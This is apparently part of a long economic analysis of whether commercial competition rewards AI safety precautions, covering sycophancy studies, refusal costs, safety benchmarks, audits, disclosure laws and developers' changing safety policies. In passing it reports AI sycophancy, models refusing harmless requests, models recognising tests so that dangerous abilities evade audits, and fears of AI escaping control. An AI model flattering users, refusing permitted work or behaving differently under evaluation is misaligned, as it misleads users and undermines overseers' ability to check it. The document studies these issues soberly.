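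In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found a limit to this preference. Their 1,500 participants made decisions about things such as investments and charitable giving, some of them after talking to a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the participant's first inclination. For a version instructed to flatter more, the gap was 59 points. Participants found that version less useful and less enjoyable. They were also slightly less willing to use it again, though the evidence for this is weak (p < 0.10).

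The two studies are compatible because Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering model with one that did not flatter, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared ordinary flattery with more of it. Users may like a moderate amount of flattery, and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already be close to that amount. If so, a developer that reduced flattery slightly would lose very few customers, but one that made its model very blunt could lose more. The studies also covered different topics, and people may want more reassurance about a quarrel than about an investment.

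OpenAI's users have complained both about GPT-4o's flattery and about losing the model. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o so flattering that many users called it unusable, and OpenAI reversed the change after a week, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, so many users protested that the company soon restored the old model for paying customers. In October its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a version of ChatGPT that could behave more like GPT-4o, and said that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about mental health.

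The protest became known as Keep4o. The title of *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) reflects users' attachment to the model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classifies the protesters' demands, which included the return of GPT-4o and an end to some safety mechanisms and behavioural restrictions. The protesters' posts show strong feelings, but not how many people used ChatGPT less. OpenAI's decision to restore the model for paying users suggests that it took the risk of losing them seriously.

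### What a refusal costs

The effect of refusals on users is easier to isolate than that of most precautions, because the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers it. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this randomness to estimate the effect. The study drew on two public collections of conversations, covering 15 models. It compared near-identical requests that the same model had refused in some cases and answered in others, and checked whether the user sent another message.

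Some models appeared in both collections, and Kireyev obtained 13 precise estimates. In seven, a refusal made users about 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, and the estimate for the newer GPT-4.1-mini was close to zero. For GPT-3.5, users may have sent more messages after a refusal, but Kireyev attributes this to persistent users who retried the same request.

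Ending a conversation is much less serious than cancelling a subscription, and the estimates come from older models and risky requests. But they help show why it matters how many conversations a filter affects. Suppose every refusal lowers the chance of another message by about 17 percentage points, the largest effect Kireyev found. A filter that refuses 0.05% of conversations, like Anthropic's improved one, would lower the average chance by less than 0.01 points. One that intervenes in 5%, the upper limit for Fable 5 at its launch, would lower it by almost 0.9 points. The second figure is probably too high, because Fable's users got an answer from a weaker model instead of a refusal.

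People also judge refusals harshly when they compare answers side by side. Kireyev cites Pasch (2025), a study of about 50,000 votes on a website where users choose between two models' answers. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of comparisons, compared with the usual 36%. The study did not adjust for differences between the requests. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that users reacted worst to direct refusals and least badly to partial help, so a developer can soften the reaction by helping with the harmless part of a request.

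Grok's growth may not reflect a large demand for fewer refusals. Fortune (2026) reports that Grok's share of the chatbot app market rose from 1.6% to 15.2% in a year, but Google's Gemini also gained over ten points in the same period. In Zou's survey that June, only 1.8% of respondents used Grok as their main assistant, so many people who try it apparently do most of their work with other assistants.

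### How to separate safety from capability

A developer could directly test whether a precaution attracts more business by offering two randomly chosen groups of customers the same model at the same price and adding the precaution for only one group. For example, one group's agents could have a monitor that stops them from deleting files without permission. The developer would tell both groups what they were getting and compare their spending six months later. The developer could not ethically remove protection against weapons requests from a random group, but it could compare narrower and broader versions of a filter if both blocked the most dangerous help.

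The test would have to be large. In the earlier example of two equal firms, a precaution with a direct cost of 1 pays for itself if it wins 1% of the market. If about half the customers would stay anyway, the test needs roughly 39,000 customers in each group to reliably detect a difference of one percentage point. Menlo's survey of 150 people has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Developers have enough customers to run such a test, but outsiders cannot.

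Anthropic's August update narrowed Fable 5's biology filters without replacing the model, so outsiders could use it to learn something about how filters affect spending. Suppose biology companies then increased their spending with Anthropic by 30%, while software companies that had rarely run into the filters increased theirs by 20%. The narrower filters could explain the extra ten percentage points. Price cuts would affect both groups, so they would probably explain little of the difference. However, Opus 5 came out shortly before the update and was also less restrictive, which could make it especially attractive to biologists and explain some of the difference.

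A choice experiment with companies' purchasing managers would be easier. It could vary a model's capability, price, error rate and length of testing independently, as Zou did with privacy and price. Managers might exaggerate how much they would pay for long testing, but their answers would at least show whether they value long testing separately from a lower error rate.

### Ford and Volvo

Car makers faced the same question in the 1950s. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, recounts that Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 in its 1956 safety campaign, and that the campaign failed to give it a competitive edge. Henry Ford II reportedly complained that his executive Robert McNamara was selling safety while Chevrolet was selling cars. An often-repeated claim is that only 2% of Ford's buyers took the belts, but it puts their price at $27, three times Arbel's figure, so the 2% is too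 doubtful to use as a measure of demand.

Volvo made the three-point belt standard in 1959, let other manufacturers use the design, and became one of the world's best-known car brands. Arbel concludes that Volvo had seen that buyers cared about safety and reliability. But like Anthropic's success, Volvo's doesn't prove that safety attracted customers, because people may have bought the cars for other qualities. Since rivals were free to copy the belt, any lasting advantage must have come mainly from Volvo's reputation. Even if safety did sell Volvos, a seat belt protects the people in the car, so its success is weak evidence of demand for precautions that protect everyone else.

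### Which buyers reward which precautions?

The gain looks most clearly positive for businesses that pay for an AI's mistakes themselves. Their number may be growing. Among Ramp's customers, customer service teams' share of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. These companies resemble Tsoy's travel agencies, so an AI that invents fewer facts and better resists malicious instructions should win their business if it doesn't cost much more. Kharazian expects such buyers to prefer cheap, fast models to the most advanced ones.

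According to Kharazian, 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. These heavy users have the most reason to want their agents monitored, so a developer could profit from a monitor that most of its customers never notice. Secure data handling also seems to attract business from companies with confidential documents, at least up to the standard their security reviews require.

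Individuals seem to value privacy, but few have paid extra for it. A smaller developer that takes a public stand on principle can gain many new users, although it may lose a large customer. Making a model less flattering could increase or reduce a developer's business. Kireyev's estimates fit the earlier judgement that narrow filters lose a developer almost no business and broad ones lose more.

The evidence of a gain is weakest for a two-month hold. Business buyers adopt new models within weeks, and none of these surveys or sales figures shows customers paying more because a developer waited.

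## What if customers cannot see how safe a model is?

A business that would happily pay for a safer model may have no way of telling which model is safer. The gain in perceived quality, q, depends both on how much buyers would value a precaution if they saw its whole effect and on how much of that effect they can observe:

q = value if fully visible × fraction visible

The earlier example of honesty training had q = 0.06, which assumed that customers noticed the whole improvement. If they notice only a quarter of it, q falls to 0.015. The training still reduces capability by 1%, so the score rises by 0.5% instead of 5%, and the extra sales are worth 0.125 instead of 1.25. The net marginal cost rises from −0.25 to 0.875.

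| Fraction visible | q | Change in score | Net marginal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.06 | +5% | −0.25 |
| 83% | 0.05 | +4% | 0 |
| 50% | 0.03 | +2% | 0.5 |
| 25% | 0.015 | +0.5% | 0.875 |
| 0% | 0 | −1% | 1.25 |

If customers see less than about 17% of the improvement, the training lowers the firm's score. Customers notice that the model has become slightly weaker but not that it makes fewer errors.

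Poor visibility makes little difference to the two-month hold, because few customers valued it anyway. If customers notice only a quarter of its benefit, its cost rises from 2.25 to 2.44. But a firm that spends nine tenths of its safety budget on honesty training goes from breaking even to a cost of about 1.03 per unit.

### Effort goes where buyers can measure it

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied employers who want several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. One of their examples is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics of such schemes feared that teachers would drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

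In the model, the employer chooses how strongly pay depends on the measured task, and the worker then divides their effort. If the measurement is exact, the best reward is:

reward = value of measured task − s × value of unmeasured task

Here, s is the effort the worker takes from the unmeasured task for each extra unit they put into the measured one. If both tasks are worth 1 per unit and s = 0.5, the employer should pay 0.5 for each unit of the measured task, half its value. If s = 1, the employer should pay no bonus. The worker may still do some of both tasks, because people in the model willingly do some work without a bonus.

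In an AI market, nobody sets the reward with the unmeasured task in mind. A customer who saves money when a chatbot invents fewer facts will pay for that improvement even if the developer does less work on catastrophic risk. Suppose each unit of work on catastrophic risk is worth three times as much to society as a unit of work on errors, and s = 0.5. If competition leads the developer to do ten more units of work on errors, the developer does five fewer on catastrophic risk, and society has a net loss equal to the value of five units of work on errors.

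The effect reverses if s is negative, meaning that work on one problem makes the other easier. A monitor that catches an agent deleting files by accident may also catch one doing it deliberately. Customers who pay for protection against accidents then also pay for some protection they cannot see.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy is to give the measurable tasks to one worker and the hard-to-measure ones to another. A developer could set up a separate team for catastrophic risk, with its own staff and computing power. That would stop researchers from drifting towards the work customers notice, but the managers who set the team's budget would still have the same commercial reason to favour that work.

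### When reputation can replace inspection

Customers can also punish a firm for a bad product after buying it. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when this is enough to make a firm keep its promises without the courts. In their model, buyers cannot check quality beforehand, but they discover it afterwards and tell everyone. A firm that cheats then loses all its future sales of high-quality goods.

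Even such perfect gossip does not guarantee quality. If competition has pushed the price down to the cost of an honest product, the firm earns nothing extra from future sales and so loses nothing by cheating. The price has to include a premium large enough to make those sales worth protecting. The firm stays honest if:

profit from cheating once / honest profit per period < (1 + i) / i

Here i is the interest rate over the time between purchases. At 5% a year, the right-hand side is 21 if customers buy once a year, about 246 if they buy every month, and only 4.6 if they buy every five years. Businesses that pay for AI every month can therefore discipline a developer well if the developer earns a decent margin and they can tell when it has cheated them.

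Customers can usually compare the safety of models when errors are frequent. A company that checks 1,000 answers from each of two models would expect to find about 40 mistakes if a model's error rate is 4% and about 20 if it is 2%. Customers can't compare the risk of a rare catastrophe this way. Suppose one developer has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a more careful one has a 0.05% chance. The chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe is about 99% for the first developer and 99.5% for the second, so customers could hardly tell them apart by their records.

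The threat of losing customers is also weak when the catastrophe that would drive them away is very unlikely. If a catastrophe would cost the developer 200 in future profit, halving the annual risk from 0.1% to 0.05% saves it 0.1 a year on average. A precaution that costs 1 a year would pay for itself only if the developer had 2,000 to lose, and a firm cannot lose more than it is worth, however much damage it does to others.

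Reputation also fails to sustain quality if everyone knows when the firm will stop selling. In the last period there are no future sales to protect, so customers expect poor quality and won't pay for anything better. The firm then has nothing to protect in the period before that either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Klein and Leffler add that a price premium can still sustain quality if nobody knows the date. But a developer that expects to win a prize soon worth far more than its current business may already care little about its customers' future orders.

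### A certificate that only some users understand

If customers cannot judge a model's quality themselves, its developer can pay someone to vouch for it. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) models this as a competition between two AI firms. A credence good is a product or service whose quality buyers may be unable to judge even after using it, such as legal advice, which can sound right but be wrong.

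The firms make their choices in three steps:

1. Each firm offers either a low-quality or a high-quality model. The high-quality one makes fewer errors, but it is slower and costs more to build and run.
2. A firm with a high-quality model decides how much to spend on certification, such as an outside audit. The certificate is always truthful, and spending more on it means that more users understand it.
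3. The firms set their prices.

Users who understand the certificate take the lower risk of errors into account. The others see only the price and the speed, so the average user's view of the better model is:

perceived advantage = fraction who understand × value of fewer errors − inconvenience of a slower model

Suppose that fewer errors are worth 12 to each customer, the slower speed reduces that value by 1, and the better model costs 2 more to run. Building it costs each firm 2 for every customer in the market. If both firms offer low quality, each earns 5. If a quarter of users can judge reliability without paid certification, a firm that was the only one to improve its model would earn 5.5 before the building cost and 3.5 after it. So neither firm improves its model, although total welfare would rise by about 2.4 per customer if one did.

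Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap. With the other settings unchanged, these are the outcomes if more users can judge reliability from the start:

| Users who can judge reliability from the start | Most a firm would pay to improve alone | Most a firm would pay to match a better rival | Outcome if building costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.95 | Both low quality |
| 50% | 1.66 | 1.88 | Both low quality |
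| 70% | 2.66 | 2.54 | Both high quality |

At 70%, a firm that improves alone gains enough customers to justify the improvement, and its rival then has to follow. Each firm ends up with 3 instead of 5, so the firms have no reason to want better-informed customers.

Liability can have the same effect without requiring anyone to understand a certificate. In this example, if a low-quality model cost its developer 5.4 more per customer in expected damages, both firms would choose high quality even if only 25% of users could judge quality. Zhang and colleagues also consider a ban on low-quality models, which works where almost everyone loses a lot from mistakes but removes cheap, fast tools that are good enough for casual use.

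The model is not based on data, and it covers a single round of competition, so it leaves out reputation. In the model, customers also conclude nothing from a missing certificate. If they assumed that a firm without one had something to hide, firms would have more reason to get certified.

The main limit is the assumption that users get all the benefits of fewer errors. A certificate for a precaution that protects only outsiders would win few customers, even if every buyer understood it.

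### Do safety scores measure safety?

Buyers who want something simpler than an audit can compare models' scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. But a developer may earn a better score just by making its model more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined how often this happens. The researchers combined each model's results on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then measured the correlation between the models' capability ranking and their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and a negative one means more capable models tend to do worse on the safety test.

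| Test | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people prefer | 79% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Does not fill gaps with stereotypes | −37% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful conduct in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's view | −67% |

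The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so the top three safety tests were at least as closely related to capability as the capability tests themselves were. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" to present a capability gain as progress on safety. The more capable models were more prone to flattery.

Those models were from 2024, but later research found similar problems. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability than to each other, though the relationship with capability was sometimes inverse.

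Scores on one version of the BBQ bias test, which counts correct answers, were more closely related to scores on reasoning tests than to scores on other bias tests. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model may get it wrong because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues report that the count of correct answers is often the only bias score developers publish with a new model.

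Refusal tests are an exception because they measure something other than capability, but models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found the same pattern among 134 models and concluded that eight well-known safety benchmarks measure three separate abilities. A buyer who sees only one safety score cannot tell which of these abilities a model has.

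A model can score well on some safety tests without making any judgement. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines R-Judge, a test in which a model reads records of AI agents at work and identifies the unsafe ones. A program that always answers "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested, because it catches every unsafe record and the headline score gives no direct credit for recognising safe ones. Rankings also depend on the test. Llama-3.1-8B came first of 18 models at not carrying out harmful tasks, but last at recognising harmless records, correctly identifying only 4% of them.

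A safety score that rises with capability can still be accurate, since a more capable model may really make fewer mistakes, and the customer benefits whatever the reason. But the link reduces what a developer earns from an extra precaution. Suppose a top safety score would raise buyers' opinion of a model by 6%, and a more capable model gets two thirds of that gain without honesty training. The training then adds only 2%, so q falls from 0.06 to 0.02 and the net marginal cost rises from −0.25 to 0.75.

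### What outsiders can find out

Customers cannot tell from test scores whether a developer forgot to switch on a safeguard. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes such a lapse, which lasted about eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. Ordinary customers could not have discovered it by using Claude. They know about it because Anthropic disclosed it in its August 2026 risk report.

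In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) wrote that the company had volunteered a lot of new information, some of it alarming, but that the mistakes were no worse than thezvi would have expected. Customers may be less understanding. A developer that admits a lapse can look less safe than a rival that had the same lapse and kept quiet, so voluntary disclosure can lose the developer business.

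A developer's own report can also be wrong or incomplete, and outside reviewers may be able to correct it. Anthropic's February 2026 report has a section on AI taking over the company's research, which METR reviewed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the work. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report in line with the review.

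In the August report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR concluded in a November review that the report understated the acceleration. In a separate assessment that month, for which it saw internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate measures the models' progress, so it does not directly contradict Anthropic's figure for research speed.

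Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, much as the users Zhang and colleagues describe have to trust a certificate. Few customers would choose a different chatbot because of METR's finding. It matters more to governments and rivals, who need to know how quickly the risks may grow.

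Reviews like these depend on the developer's cooperation. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and note that most such efforts remain voluntary. Three American states have begun to require some of them:

- **California:** SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers.
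- **New York:** The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.
- **Illinois:** SB 315, a similar law, takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will also require an independent audit every year, which Morrison Foerster, a law firm, describes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as a first among the states.

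Customers can read what a developer has promised in its published framework, the authorities learn what has gone wrong from incident reports, and auditors can check whether the developer kept its promises. An auditor might have found the missing filters long before eleven months had passed. The duty to disclose also applies to every large developer, so an honest one is less likely to lose out to a rival that discloses nothing.

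New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). That is at most 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue, so the laws will probably affect developers more through what customers, investors and courts learn from the disclosures.

Audits also have limits. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to recognise when they are being tested, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. An auditor can confirm that a developer ran its tests and kept its filters on, but may be no better than the developer at finding a dangerous ability that does not show up in tests.

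Suppose the laws nevertheless raised the fraction of every precaution that customers can see from 25% to 90%. Honesty training would become profitable again, with a net marginal cost of −0.1 instead of 0.875. The two-month hold would still cost about 2.28, because even customers who could see it would prefer the newer model. Disclosure helps with a hold mainly by showing each developer whether its rivals are waiting too.

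## What have developers done with precautions that cost them time?

If competition works as described so far, we would expect developers to keep or expand precautions that improve the product. We would also expect them to weaken precautions that delay or withhold capability, or to promise them only if rivals do the same. It would be strong evidence against this prediction if a developer held back a valuable model while a rival sold an equally good one, and no law or customer required it to.

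Developers' safety policies offer a partial test of how they treat precautions that slow them down, because each version is dated and the companies usually explain what they changed. But a company can weaken a promise in its policy without changing what it does, or keep a promise it never has to act on.

### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, updated on 15 April 2025, sets out the safeguards a model needs against severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It requires safeguards before OpenAI releases a model with "High" capability, such as one that could help a novice make a known biological weapon. If a model reaches "Critical" capability, OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified good enough safeguards.

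If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, the framework also allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements for that type of risk. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

These conditions rule out a simple race to the bottom, but the least careful developer can still determine how far the others lower their safeguards. Suppose three developers have safeguards rated 80, 70 and 40 on some scale. If the first two both had OpenAI's clause, each could drop to just above 40. The condition on overall risk may not prevent this, because another poorly guarded model adds little danger when a similar one is already on sale.

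The clause did not lower any safeguard when OpenAI adopted it. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. The Decoder noted that the update came shortly after reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

The framework gives more weight to automated tests, which OpenAI said suit more frequent releases, while keeping slower expert studies as a check. This is what we would expect if competition discouraged precautions that take time. But a faster test isn't necessarily worse, and a developer without rivals would also want its tests to finish sooner.

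### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0 of the policy (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed that unilateral commitment.

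The new version promises delay only in certain situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and no competitor is close | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures | To match or exceed their measures | Yes, until it does |
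| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The table lists no promise to delay in a close race where at least one rival is careless. Under the contest rule, a firm has the most to lose by waiting in such a race, so the change fits the prediction well.

OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's promises also work differently when a rival's behavior is uncertain. OpenAI must confirm that a rival is careless before it can loosen its safeguards, so they stay in place if it is unsure. Anthropic's second promise applies only when it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors are careful, and without that evidence it is free to continue.

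Anthropic kept some of its fixed commitments. It promised to keep filters against chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as its first ones, whatever its competitors do. It also added public risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. Few customers are likely to choose Claude because of a risk report, so Anthropic's precautions go beyond those that improve the product. The fixed commitments it kept or added mostly take staff time and computing power and don't require it to stop development.

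Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement. It had put its existing safeguards in place at "reasonable costs", but thought those for more capable models might be impossible without help from other companies and governments. It cited the research organisation RAND, which had found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible". It also said that tests had not clearly shown whether models had crossed the policy's danger thresholds, and that American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

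In the policy, Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen. The February change therefore removed a delay that Anthropic might have faced later but had not yet faced.

An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

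The change lost Anthropic some trust among people who follow AI safety. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments, and that many now expected it to do little that would interfere with its business plans. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute instead thought the policy had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm chatbots already do.

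Anthropic had also narrowed a requirement in May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards. Its security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that someone seeking help with a weapon would be more likely to trick the model than steal it. That may be right, but the timing is also consistent with Anthropic making the requirement easier to meet just as it took effect.

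### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, six to ten weeks after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general sale, citing a large increase in hacking ability. Selected organisations could use the model to secure their software through Project Glasswing. General customers had to wait until 9 June for Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with filters on dangerous requests.

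The danger was at least partly real. A review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding flaws was unclear. The model was also valuable for other work. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR found that the model could work on a task for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure.

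Withholding such a model looks like a counterexample, since no rival had promised to do the same. The cost depends on how many sales Anthropic lost. If the model would have raised Anthropic's share of a market worth 100 a year by 10 percentage points until a rival caught up, then waiting ten weeks, the longest the gap can have been, would have cost Anthropic about 1.9 in sales.

Ramp's figures show no such loss, with Anthropic passing OpenAI in the month of the restriction and holding a larger share by October. But Anthropic was still selling its other models, and its share might have risen faster if Mythos had been on general sale.

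The restriction may also have earned trust, especially among the organisations that got early access. In a June essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used Mythos Preview as his main example of why governments needed to act on AI risks. A company that has just withheld a model can make that case more convincingly. But no survey measured customers' trust just before and after the restriction, so any commercial gain is a guess.

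Anthropic may also have restricted access to Mythos because it had limited computing capacity. If it could have served only half of the extra demand, the loss in the example would fall from 1.9 to about 1. The high price of Fable 5 suggests that models of this class are expensive to run. But a company that only wanted to conserve computing capacity could have sold access to the highest bidders. Anthropic instead chose organisations that could use the model to secure software, which fits its stated reason better, though it may have had both reasons.

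Anthropic's lead probably reduced the competitive disadvantage of waiting, as a lead does in Armstrong and colleagues' model. If rivals needed seven months to match Anthropic's model, a ten-week hold would use up only about a third of the lead. Epoch AI's estimate covers hacking, so the lead in other work may have been shorter.

Withholding a model from customers sets a developer back less in a capability race than pausing development, because its researchers can keep using and improving the model. In February Anthropic gave up a promise that could have stopped its research, and in April it accepted a limit on its sales. A company that cared more about the capability race than about a few weeks of revenue would make both choices.

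The restriction is therefore good evidence that competition does not prevent every voluntary delay, but weaker evidence that a developer would wait if a rival were close behind, or would wait for as long as a year.

### The call to pace the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He wrote that Anthropic had tried to create a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety, but he had since become convinced that investing in risk prevention was not enough and that capabilities had to advance more slowly so that prevention could keep up.

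On the day Anthropic's CEO called for slowing AI development, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the call (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Fudenberg and Koh write that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported it.

In July, over 1,200 employees of leading AI developers, including Amodei, had already asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, according to Fortune (2026). On 6 September, *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies shared safety standards.

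A chief executive gives up very little by endorsing a slowdown. Amodei's essay did not obviously slow Anthropic, his own company. The acceleration that METR found there happened in October, a month after the essay.

The AI Daily Brief reported that critics of the employees' July statement had already asked why the industry wanted Washington to stop work that it could stop itself. One answer is that a rule that binds every firm removes the loss from delaying alone, so a firm can sincerely want the rule even if it refuses to slow down by itself.

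A firm could also want the law because it is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The company had just finished two profitable quarters and was preparing to go public. Karpf also objected to industry self-regulation. Fudenberg and Koh cite other critics who warned that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits.

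Suppose a leader and a challenger have capability scores of 60 and 40 and split a market worth 100 a year in proportion to their scores. Without a rule, the challenger would reach 50 within a year, and the leader's share would fall to about 55%. A rule that froze both firms' capabilities would keep the split at 60/40, so the leader would gain about 5 a year from the rule and the challenger would lose the same amount.

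The effect reverses if the rule slows only the most capable model. The challenger could then keep improving until it reached 60, and the two firms would split the market equally. Restraint works this way in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the firm behind keeps racing until it catches up. A leader protecting its position would therefore prefer a freeze on everyone, while a follower would prefer a limit on only the most capable model.

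This makes Musk's support hard to interpret. SpaceXAI had far fewer of Ramp's business customers than Anthropic or OpenAI, so he was probably not protecting a lead, but a trailing company could gain from slowing the leaders. Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance work, which partly answers the charge of protecting incumbents. That recommendation does not settle how a slowdown would affect a small company about to catch up.

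The proposals became more specific in November, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for legislation and described voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, counts five principles:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- outside evaluators inside the companies, with access like that of employees
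- a speed limit to prevent fully automated AI research from improving AI without human researchers
- pacing of the frontier as a whole

The first three would make it easier for rivals to verify each other's restraint. Only the last two directly limit speed, and a company would lose the most by adopting those two if its rivals did not.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI while itself warning that such AI could escape human control. The statement also accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, staff and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests.

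According to *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026), the organisers cited the February decision to drop unilateral commitments to pause. The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Max Tegmark. Others want AI built as fast as possible, so the signatories cannot all want Anthropic to slow down, and the number of famous names is weak evidence of support for any particular precaution.

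The statement's claim that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly" is a poor description of the February change, because Anthropic published the new policy with a long explanation on the day it took effect. The charge about branding is harder to dismiss. Few customers read safety policies, so a reputation for safety can raise perceived quality even after the company has dropped a promise that helped create it. Ramp's figures show no sign that businesses punished Anthropic for the change, though that may be only because they wanted its models.

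An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company had tried to show it could build AI carefully and succeed commercially, and that it remained true to its vision. This general defence is the nearest thing to an answer from Anthropic, but Nolan does not present it as a reply to the statement, and it does not address the dropped commitment. Anthropic's fullest defence of dropping the commitment is still the one it gave in February, that a careful developer cannot make the world safe by stopping alone.

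Investors' reaction to the statement is weak evidence of the brand's value. Nolan reports that Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading and had fallen closer to $1 trillion by 28 November, but many things besides the statement could have moved the price.

### Was competition the reason?

Developers may have made some of these decisions because their views of risk changed, not because of competition. This explanation best fits Amodei's September call for a slowdown, because he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically fast since about the summer. Days earlier, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, had put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, according to Fortune (2026). But greater fear of disaster explains only why Amodei wanted a slowdown, while competition helps explain why he asked for one that would also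 apply to his rivals.

A change in Anthropic's view of risk explains the February decision much less well. The company had not concluded that its models were safer than it once thought. It said it could no longer argue strongly that their biological risks were low, but could not show that they were high either. A company that cared only about risk might have responded to that uncertainty by keeping its promise to pause.

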